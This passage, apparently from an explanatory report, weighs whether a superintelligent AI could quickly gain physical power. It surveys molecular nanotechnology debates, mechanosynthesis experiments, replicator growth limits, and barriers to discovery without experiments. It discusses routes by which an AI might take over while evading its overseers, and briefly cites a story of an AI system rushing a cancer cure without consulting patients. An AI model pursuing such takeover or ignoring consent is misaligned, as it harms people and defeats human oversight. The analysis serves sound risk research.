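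Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as solvent and random motion do in a flask. Because the machine would hold reactive molecules apart until they were meant to react, most unwanted reactions would never start. He calculated that suitable steps could run about a million times a second with very few errors. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the molecules or the angle of approach, or give up on making the intended product.

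Smalley's last letter contains his best argument. Twenty atoms have 60 coordinates, three for each, and a reaction follows a particular path through all 60. An arm that pushes one molecule against another controls about six, three for position and three for orientation. The molecules will react, but usually not in the intended way. Smalley suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

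Smalley's argument proves less than he thought. A chemist with a flask controls none of those 60 coordinates individually and still gets useful products, because the forces between atoms mostly determine how they move. Drexler won the argument about fingers, but Smalley was right that somebody had to find the reactions and show by experiment that they worked.

Smalley's claim about water was also rather strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) mentions enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures far outside the usual range for life, and notes that the protein complex which makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in ordinary watery surroundings. Even if Smalley were entirely right, the danger from machines that copy themselves would remain. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that his two objections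 are to mechanosynthesis, the making of molecules by mechanically positioning the parts, and not to self-replication.

### What living cells prove

Cells show that physics allows molecular machines that copy themselves. *The future of nanotechnology* calls the machinery of the cell Drexler's most compelling argument. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, walking at up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes can make almost any protein to order. Algae a few thousandths of a millimetre wide run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day.

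It is much less clear that cells show the factories in *Nanosystems* could work. A cell is wet and soft and relies on random motion to bring its parts together, whereas Drexler's designs are stiff and dry and put each part in a set place. A biologist who commented on *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, listed several differences. Life uses a few dozen standard building blocks and does not arrange atoms at will. It makes mistakes constantly (the commenter estimated that about a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have a wrong part somewhere) and spends a great deal of energy repairing itself. On this view, biology shows that actual molecular machines are unlike Drexler's designs.

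Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution is a poor designer. It can produce a complicated structure only if the intermediate steps are useful. If an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in one animal in ten, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, so natural selection can hardly ever favour the improvement. Evolution also builds mainly with proteins, and the forces that hold them in their folded shapes are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers have neither restriction. Birds proved that flight was possible, and aircraft now carry ten thousand times as much cargo as the strongest bird.

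Another commenter on *For FAI* pointed out that the aircraft needs concentrated fuel and an industrial economy to supply it. A jet carries freight better than a goose does, but it cannot live on grass or reproduce. Perhaps the most capable molecular machines will likewise depend heavily on power supplies and purified ingredients from elsewhere. That would matter a good deal, because the takeover scenario requires machines that surpass cells and can also do without human industry.

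Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would store oxygen at high pressure in a tiny diamond or sapphire-like vessel and deliver 236 times as much to the tissues as the same volume of natural cells, so that a person could hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody can build it, and they concede that Freitas's exact design may well not work, but they use it to show how far biology probably is from the physical limits. The design is quite good evidence for that, but we can infer little from it about how long reaching those limits would take.

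### The 2006 review and the experiments since

The National Research Council gave an official opinion in 2006 at the request of the US Congress. Its committee found that self-assembly, in which parts come together through their own random motion, was already good enough to make materials and simple devices. It saw a difficulty with complex objects because self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a serious fault rises with the number of parts until hardly anything works.

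The committee would not commit itself on Drexler's factories. It said his arguments were based on accepted science, but experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. Nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a factory could perform, how often it would make mistakes, how fast it would run or how much energy it would waste. The committee compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on travelling into space by rocket, and with studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space about half a century after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experiments, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed this as an improvement on earlier reports from Washington.

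One group was already trying. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, tells the story of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. (titotal is the pseudonym of a physicist who simulates matter at this scale.) The plan had four steps:

1. Place atoms on diamond mechanically.
2. Assemble complex structures under the control of a program.
3. Do this in many places at once.
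4. Build a factory that can copy itself.

The group hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023.

Nearly all of its published work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool with a germanium tip carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, where they bonded as intended. But when the tool pulled away, the carbon tended to come with it. Because of this sticky-fingers problem, the germanium tool failed in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, but titotal finds this hard to believe.

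Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to test them in the laboratory. After ten months of working with diamond, his team had only a few blurred images of the surface, and without a clear image nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal concluded in 2023 that, at the existing rate of research, Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He also noted that optimists had guessed badly, including Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

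The first step has since gone much better, though on silicon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works for CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Their microscope reverses the usual arrangement, so that molecules standing on a surface act as the tools and the workpiece is a flat silicon chip that moves above them. The team first removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot. It then lowers the chip towards a tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and takes an image after each step. When the team raises the chip, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon stays on the silicon.

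This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The team arranged nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X. It also added carbon to carbon, making chains of four atoms that no one had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%.

These results partly support both Smalley and Drexler. The tool is a single molecule that has no extra fingers and lets go. This is how Drexler said it would work. But the team also found that the same carbon pairs formed many different arrangements on bare silicon without the prepared spots, so pushing molecules together was not enough, as Smalley had argued. The list of dependable reactions is still short. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same company, adds the removal of silicon atoms and reports several new structures of carbon and silicon.

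The success rates are also far below what a large structure would require. If the four transfers are independent, the chance that all of them succeed at the first try is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. If Drexler's 3,500-atom gear took 1,750 transfers of two atoms each, and each had a 93% success rate, the chance of a perfect gear would be less than one in 10^50. To get a perfect gear half the time, the team would need to fail only about once in 2,500 transfers, some 180 times less often than now. Checking and repairing after each step would help greatly, as it does in cells, but it also takes time. The experiments also run at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with one tool at a time.

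Progress on proteins has been faster. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Drexler's 1981 hunch that engineers could learn to design proteins was right, and AI has largely solved the prediction problem too. A protein that folds as intended is still a long way from a machine that builds things other than proteins. No one has demonstrated a device, soft or stiff, that can make a working copy of itself from simple ingredients and also build other things to order.

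People who know this still disagree about what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, answered titotal by asking whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful factory of this sort at about 50%, and of one made of diamond-like material at about 5%, though he admitted he had more or less made up the numbers. titotal thought it very likely that something more impressive than bacteria was possible in principle, but expected slow laboratory work to delay even a superintelligence.

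### The arithmetic of doubling

Popular accounts of nanotechnology often rely on repeated doubling. If one cell weighs a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and the number of cells doubles every 20 minutes, the total mass after *n* doublings is 2^n picograms.

| Doublings | Time | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes | a billionth of a gram |
| 30 | 10 hours | a milligram |
| 40 | 13 hours 20 minutes | a gram |
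| 50 | 16 hours 40 minutes | a kilogram |
| 60 | 20 hours | a tonne |
| 102 | 34 hours | all the living matter on Earth |
| 132 | 44 hours | nearly the Earth itself |

The speed in the table is realistic. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, as Freitas (2000) notes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, and Drexler calculated that one of his factories could make its own mass in about 17 minutes. Yet bacteria have been doubling for more than three billion years without ever reaching the mass of the Earth. A commenter on *For FAI* had a physics professor who liked to say that bacteria are already grey goo, the popular name for runaway replicators.

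The first limit on exponential growth is food. Each doubling uses about as much material as all the earlier ones combined, so growth stops suddenly. If a flask holds enough sugar for one gram of bacteria, growth stops after about 13 hours, and ten times as much sugar extends growth by only an hour and six minutes. In a large colony, the cells in the middle starve while those at the edge keep growing, and the mass no longer doubles at regular intervals. Machines could also run short of one element. Freitas compared the elements in some early designs with those available in living things and in rock, and found that a shortage of sulphur alone might make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas and Merkle add that real replicators would wear out.

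Heat also limits how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world, which Freitas's title calls "ecophagy". He assumed that making a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules as heat. A kilogram of them that doubled in 20 minutes would therefore give off about 83 kilowatts, as much as 40 electric heaters. If the machines made half the mass of all living things in one doubling, they would release heat more than a thousand times faster than the Earth receives sunlight, which would destroy both them and the living matter they feed on. Freitas calculated that machines would need about 20 months to consume all living matter if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

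The 20-month estimate is reassuring about the scenario in which replicators destroy everything within days, but less so about the danger in general. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. McCluskey objects that replicators could do damage as bad as total destruction, from a human point of view, long before they had released most of the heat. Freitas's hope also depends on defences that use nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, which people would lack if a superintelligence had it first.

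A takeover also does not require machines that eat the biosphere. A system could build factories and supply its machines with electricity and purified ingredients, as a manufacturer would. Even at one doubling a day, which is far slower than bacteria, a picogram of machines would become a tonne in two months. The time to multiply the machines, as it appears in the inequality for decisive strategic advantage, may therefore be fairly short even on conservative assumptions. Most of the uncertainty is about how long it would take to get the first machine to work.

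### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares treat molecular nanotechnology as one of several routes that would each be sufficient for a superintelligence to take over. They think a superintelligence would probably find some technology at least as powerful, but they say their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument" of their book, and the book's takeover story leaves it out.

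Critics object to how prominent the nanotechnology example is. *For FAI*, written by someone who had worked in materials science, fully accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth, by manipulating people and rigging elections if need be. But the confident talk of molecular machines set off "every crackpot alarm I have" and made the writer nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. A reader who thinks nanobots are silly may stop before reaching the claims about goals and training.

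Nintil's essay assumes that the pessimists about technology are right, so nanotechnology never goes beyond biology and no new scientific discovery gives the AI special power. It also assumes that the AI is no more persuasive than a gifted con artist. Such a system could still be dangerous because it would think fast, remember everything and plan well. However, the essay takes the AI's hostile goal as given, so it addresses only whether the AI could win a conflict, not whether one would occur.

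An AI takeover by means of nanotechnology can't be more likely than an AI takeover by any means, even though the added detail makes the story sound more plausible. One commenter on *For FAI*, however, considered nanotechnology just one of a dozen ways in which an AI might use new or existing technology. If ten independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 65%. But the routes may well not be independent. If they all require a system to do difficult laboratory science quickly and unobserved, and none can, then most of them fail together and the total chance is not much more than 10%.

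Whether a takeover would require nanotechnology therefore depends on its speed. A system that went from a single data centre to overwhelming physical power within weeks would need nanotechnology or something equally remarkable. A slower takeover could use robots, mines and ordinary factories, which people already build. It would take years and a great deal of land and electricity, much of the activity would be visible, and the machines would need people to keep them running for most of that time.

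## How far reasoning alone can produce new technology

Every account in which superior knowledge soon turns into physical power depends on a superintelligence being able to do most of the design work by reasoning, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume it could for molecular machines. If it first had to run thousands of slow experiments, its rivals would have time to catch up and its overseers would have time to notice.

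### Three barriers to discovery

Nielsen describes three barriers that even a superintelligence would meet:

- An intellectual barrier. Some ideas are hard for any mind to find. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might still struggle with NP-hard problems, a class of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzle grows.
- A resource barrier. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. Cleverness helped them build better detectors, which probably lowered the bill.
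- An experimental barrier. Some facts about the world have to come from observation.

Nielsen illustrates how high the experimental barrier can be by imagining a scientist with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. This scientist would still be surprisingly bad at medicine, because the human body is the product of countless accidents in its evolution, ancestry and surroundings. The scientist might deduce from the theory that something like DNA was possible, but not that people contain it. Climate science, psychology and astrophysics also depend on such accidents.

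In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) similarly imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, bound only by the laws of physics, because any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one. If Nielsen's scientist could not work out what people are made of even with unlimited computing power, no data centre would be enough either.

Pure thought does much better where people already have a very accurate theory. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Its inventors discovered this new phenomenon by thinking about computation, without a laboratory. Water is a harder case. Physicists know the equation that governs its molecules, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had derived from it the equations that engineers use for flowing water. He expects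 that a great many undiscovered phenomena are hidden in existing theories, and that a superintelligence would find them.

However, someone has to observe an accidental fact only once, and a superintelligence that had read the scientific literature would start with several centuries of observations. Its plans would depend on how many new facts it needed, which could be none for a code and thousands for a drug.

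### What limits a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, approaches the problem as an economist might. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much extra intelligence would add to a given task. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory may likewise be short of something other than ideas. He lists five things that could hold such a system back:

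- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny errors grow. If an error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days.
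- Constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trials and people's habits.
- The laws of physics.

Constraints from humans, such as ethical rules, slow an aligned system more than a misaligned one. Amodei assumes that an aligned system would not break laws or hurt people to save time, but a misaligned one might. In Russell's story about the cure for cancer, the system gets its results within weeks because it does not ask the patients. We therefore cannot infer how fast a careless AI could advance medicine from an estimate for a careful one.

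Amodei treats some of these limits as temporary. A system might invent a test on cells to replace a slow test on animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. He also rejects the common complaint that AI can only analyse the data people give it. The system he has in mind would design experiments and carry them out by controlling laboratory robots or directing people.

His best-known estimate is that such AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He believes that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that more talent would make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. His main example is CRISPR. Scientists had known about this bacterial defence system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, and for most of that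 time they seem to have lacked only the idea.

The CRISPR story is good evidence that experiments are not always the bottleneck, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because it comes from a list of ideas that worked. Biologists have also had many ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory, and a faster thinker would produce more of those too. Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, calls his estimates guesses.

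### The time that thinking cannot save

A simple formula shows how waiting limits the gain from faster thought. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the physical world, and let *s* be the number of times faster the thinking becomes. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Suppose a ten-year project involves nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, so that *w* is 10%. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes about 13 months. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes a year, so the speed-up can never be more than tenfold. A hundredfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up no more than 1% of the original time.

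Amodei reasons slightly differently, because he expects a system to run many experiments at once. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. Running experiments in parallel increases the number of discoveries but doesn't shorten the time each one takes. A plan that requires six rounds of two-week experiments, with each round building on the last, takes twelve weeks even if the system runs a million experiments in every round.

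To take over, a system needs one sufficiently powerful technology, not a century of general science, so the shortest possible wait matters more than the average rate of progress. Developing that technology could take many rounds of experiment or only a few. Rounds in medicine are slow. The mRNA COVID vaccines won approval remarkably fast, in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. Rounds in chemistry can take hours, though some reactions take days or weeks.

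### Why exact chemistry is out of reach

Much of chemistry could in principle be worked out by reasoning alone, because the Schrödinger equation, known since 1926, predicts how electrons hold atoms together in almost any molecule or material. The equation is difficult to solve because every electron repels every other, so nobody can work out what one electron does without taking account of all the rest.

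Chemists usually describe a molecule by its orbitals, the regions that its electrons can occupy. An orbital can hold two electrons if they have opposite spins, which physicists call up and down. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the orbitals. Levine, Hait and colleagues (2019), in *CASSCF with Extremely Large Active Spaces*, give the number of these configurations for *M* orbitals:

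number of configurations = C(M, electrons with spin up) × C(M, electrons with spin down)

C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *M*. With one up electron, one down electron and two orbitals, each electron can occupy either orbital, so there are four configurations. When half of the *N* electrons have each spin, the number of configurations in *M* orbitals is C(*M*, *N*/2) squared, which grows very quickly.

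| Electrons and orbitals | Configurations |
|---|---|
| 2 in 2 | 4 |
| 10 in 10 | 63,504 |
| 18 in 18 | 2.4 billion |
| 22 in 22 | 500 billion |
| 36 in 36 | 8 × 10^19 |

The calculation has to find a number for each configuration that measures how much it contributes to the molecule's true state. Levine and colleagues wrote in 2019 that modern computers could routinely handle 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, and that the largest supercomputers could partly carry out the calculation for 22 in 22. Going from 18 in 18 to 36 in 36 makes the list of numbers about 35 billion times longer. Storing that list once, at eight bytes per number, would take about 660 million terabytes. Each additional electron and orbital multiplies the length of the list by nearly four, so a computer a thousand times more powerful could handle only about five more of each.

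*Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao et al., 2025) reports what was then the largest exact calculation, which gave the energy of a single magnesium atom, with 12 electrons. The calculation had just over 10^15 configurations, about a thousand times the previous record, and took 8.6 hours on 1,500 linked computers. The seven lists it needed would have filled 112,000 terabytes, but the team compressed them to 457.

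### Cheaper methods and their errors

Chemists avoid the problem by accepting approximate answers. Their most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the huge list of configurations with the electron density, the amount of electron cloud at each point in space. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory would be exact if anyone knew one missing term, the exchange-correlation functional. Physicists have searched for an accurate general version for more than 60 years, and users now choose from hundreds of approximations.

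The computing time for the simplest versions grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and it grows faster for more accurate methods. Suppose a calculation on 100 electrons takes one minute. A calculation on 1,000 electrons would then take about 17 hours if the time grows with the cube, ten weeks if it grows with the fifth power, and 19 years if it grows with the seventh. All of these methods are far faster than the exact one, but a superintelligence with a limited supply of computers would still have to choose between speed and accuracy.

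Small errors in calculated energies can greatly change the predicted speed of a reaction. Chemists aim for an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed by a factor of about five. An error of 3 kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of more than 150, so a reaction predicted to take an hour could take a week.

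Rough calculations are still very useful for screening. A chemist who wants a better catalyst can calculate the properties of thousands of candidates, discard most of them, and make only the best few. Luise and colleagues complain that a large share of the candidates selected with current methods fail in the laboratory. A superintelligence with better approximations would waste fewer experiments, but it would probably still have to do some.

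### An enzyme that seemed to need a quantum computer

A problem may still be solvable even if the computation required by the exact method grows exponentially. Some bacteria have an enzyme, nitrogenase, that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia at a small cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms. The standard model of this cluster has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which gives roughly 4 × 10^35 configurations by the formula above. Researchers had often used the cluster as a test case for future quantum computers because ordinary computers seemed unable to handle it.

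In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary computers to estimate the model's lowest energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Previous attempts had been off by around 60 kilocalories per mole. The team realised that the cluster has many competing states but that each is fairly simple, so they could search for the lowest by comparing candidates. They began with 78,750 rough guesses, kept the best 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods to fewer and fewer of them. Two quite different methods then gave nearly the same answer. The most demanding part took about 2.8 million processor-hours, which is within reach of a large research group.

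Real molecules usually have some structure that a clever enough chemist can exploit, so that not every configuration has to be treated as equally important. A superintelligence would presumably find more of these shortcuts than people have. People who hope that mathematics alone will hold a superintelligence back often argue that there are too many configurations for anyone to design a complicated material without building it, but they leave out these shortcuts.

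The same study also shows why experiments remain useful. Zhai and colleagues had to extrapolate to reach their final figure, and their model leaves out much of the surrounding protein. They regard the lowest energy as only a starting point for explaining how the enzyme works. Their calculations left three families of states close together in energy, and an experiment that labelled particular iron atoms had already ruled out one of them.

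### Learning the answer from examples

A model trained on enough examples can skip the exact calculation. AlphaFold, Hassabis and Jumper's protein-folding system, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks without solving the Schrödinger equation. It learned to do this from known shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that scientists had filled over decades by making proteins and measuring them. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* credits the growth of the collection with making such ambitious methods possible.

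AlphaFold's developers also used more computation to improve its accuracy without new measurements of protein shapes. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, they used a trained version of the network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins. They then trained the network again from scratch on the measured shapes and the predictions in which it had high confidence. The new version was considerably more accurate. The method still needed the existing measurements to train the first version.

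AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. It is good evidence against the earlier claim that protein folding was too complex for any computer, and superintelligences might have similar success in other fields. But nobody had collected a comparable set of examples for most of those fields, so a system would first have to obtain one.

In some parts of chemistry, a system can calculate its own training examples. Skala, the model that Luise and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a learned version of the missing term in density functional theory. It was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all of which came from slow and very accurate calculations. Those calculations only had to be done once, and the finished model needs little more computation than the simplest methods. Its average error on a standard set of tests is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, which is lower than that of the more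 computationally demanding methods chemists commonly use but not yet chemical accuracy. An earlier version trained on 150,000 examples was less accurate, so more calculation may well improve the model further.

This removes the need for a laboratory only where an accurate theory already exists and someone can run it at least some of the time. Skala's tests cover main-group elements, such as carbon and oxygen, but not metal clusters like the one in nitrogenase. Skala was trained mostly on molecules in their lowest-energy state, and *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests it on excited molecules, stresses that learned models need careful checking outside the area they were trained on. A new kind of machine would almost by definition be outside that area, so predictions about it would need such checking.

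### Engineers can choose their problems

Medicine may be a misleading guide to what a superintelligence could build, because a doctor has to treat the human body as it is, while an engineer can choose a design that is easy to predict, as Drexler did. A superintelligence could likewise avoid every material whose behaviour it could not calculate, and leave generous safety margins in the rest. Engineers already build bridges that stand up on the first try.

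This seems right, but even a well-chosen design has to work in a particular place with particular materials. A calculation about pure silicon is little help in predicting how silicon with unknown impurities will behave. Thompson's circuit stopped working properly when someone opened a window. Bridges are predictable partly because engineers have so much experience with steel and concrete, including failures.

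Small uncertainties also add up. If a plan has ten untested steps and each has a 90% chance of working the first time, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance rises to about 90%. A superintelligence might well reach 99% on steps close to what people already do. Nobody knows how reliable its predictions would be for the first machine of a new kind, such as an assembler, so the superintelligence would have good reason to test them.

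### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics shows what AI can do when no experiments are needed. AI has settled the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof in November, along with computer-checkable versions.

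Another result from that month bears more directly on chemistry, which involves a lot of arithmetic with large tables of numbers called matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible way to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. The old record was about n^2.37, and many experts had expected the answer to be n^2. AI found a faster method and also proved that no intelligence, however great, will ever find a much better one. Methods of this kind often save time only when the matrices are enormous, so chemists may not notice much difference.

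These proofs are strong evidence that the intellectual barrier is falling quickly. They provide no evidence about the other two, because a mathematician can check a proof without buying equipment or waiting for anything to grow.

Biology is a more mixed case. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Amodei's argument looks considerably stronger if AI can find in a day what might otherwise go unnoticed for 25 years. However, the agents searched DNA sequences that people had already collected, and as of early October nobody had done the laboratory work needed to learn what the enzymes did.

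It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Either way, the episode is evidence of how well AI can search existing data, perhaps with help.

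### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

A superintelligence could lower the experimental barrier by choosing its experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. For comparison, the study took the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude used its experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and this measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

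That is impressive, since the comparison was with the best of the experts and not the average. If the skill carried over to chemistry, a programme that would take a good chemist 23 weeks of laboratory time might take 10. But the experiments in *TasteVal* were computer programs, which give clean results and have no physical accidents. It is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain in a real laboratory, and even a tenfold improvement would leave some experiments to do.

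Laboratory work also requires practical skill, which AI advice may not supply. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks, which is a reason not to assume that anyone with a good adviser can do good science. The trial is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, though, because it used mid-2025 models and novices, and a system that hired experienced technicians would not face the same difficulty.

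It might also use robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked up and packed car parts with 96% success. This was a single type of task in a factory, where the parts are always the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran a more general test in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), giving language models control of a simulated humanoid and setting them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

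A 96% success rate is good for packing boxes, where people can step in when a robot drops something, but poor for running a laboratory alone. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete a 20-step experiment on fewer than half of its attempts. To work without people, an AI system would need robots that could notice and repair their own mistakes. Robots have improved quickly, so the 96% figure is better evidence of how much AI depends on people in 2026 than of how long that dependence will last.

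### A technology explosion and an industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very rapid AI progress, expects AI to overcome the barriers fairly quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do much of the work of human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They think it would probably compress decades of progress into years or even months. Their estimate is somewhat bolder than Amodei's estimate for biology, and it covers technology in general.

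Some writers distinguish a technology explosion from an industrial explosion. In a technology explosion, AI systems that do research produce inventions much faster than people do. In an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so production itself speeds up. Inventions could arrive quickly while factories took much longer to follow, and a takeover that depended on physical power would probably need some new technology and some industrial growth.

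The forecast of a technology explosion rests mainly on the assumption that AI could replace human researchers, including in hands-on research. It also assumes that a huge increase in research effort would produce a huge increase in results, which depends on how well reasoning can substitute for equipment.

Two simple formulas show how much this second assumption matters. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of equipment, both starting at 1. If the two are poor substitutes, research output might be 2 / (1/T + 1/E). If they are better substitutes, it might be the square root of T × E. The table shows research output as thinking increases and equipment stays the same.

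| Thinking | Output with poor substitutes | Output with better substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 |

If thinking is a poor substitute for equipment, no amount of extra thinking can more than double the output, because researchers end up waiting for the same few instruments. Ten thousand times as much thinking produces a century of progress in a year if it substitutes better. Both formulas are plausible for some fields. Particle physics may be closer to the first, while mathematics would gain even more than the second predicts because it needs hardly any equipment.

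An industrial explosion would supply the missing equipment. If equipment also grew tenfold, output in the bottom row would rise from 2 to 20 under the stricter formula. At its growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy takes roughly 23 years to double and more than 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Factories that could double their own number every year would grow a thousandfold in a decade.

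How fast robots could double in number depends on which part takes longest to make. Robots might assemble other robots in hours, but each one would need chips, and a modern chip factory takes years to build and contains some of the most complicated machines in the world. Until robots could make those machines, the supply of chips would limit how fast their numbers could grow.

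## Concerned AGI optimists on giving the system the right goals

A "concerned AGI optimist" expects AGI to do great good and regards control and alignment as real, solvable problems. The label is descriptive, and the people it fits have no common programme and would rarely use it to introduce themselves. As long as an AI system depends on chips that only humans can make, humans have a chance to correct its goals. Many people who expect great things of AI think humans can use that chance well.

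### Where they stand among other views

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, splits the alignment problem into the claim that superintelligent agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently and the claim that they might want to. He asks for the claims to be judged separately, because someone who finds the first one silly can still admit that, if it were true, everyone would be relying on the machines' goodwill. Concerned optimists take the first claim seriously and think people can make the second one false.

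Some optimists see no serious danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk of extinction at about zero. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, defends a milder version of this view by comparing two unsolved problems. In 2016 nobody could build an electric car that ran for 600 kilometres on one charge, but engineers knew roughly how to get there, by continuing to improve batteries. Nor could anyone fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, and no existing research pointed towards a way to do it. Agar thinks the control problem is like the electric car problem, so he considers it rational to continue developing AI on the assumption that a solution will be found.

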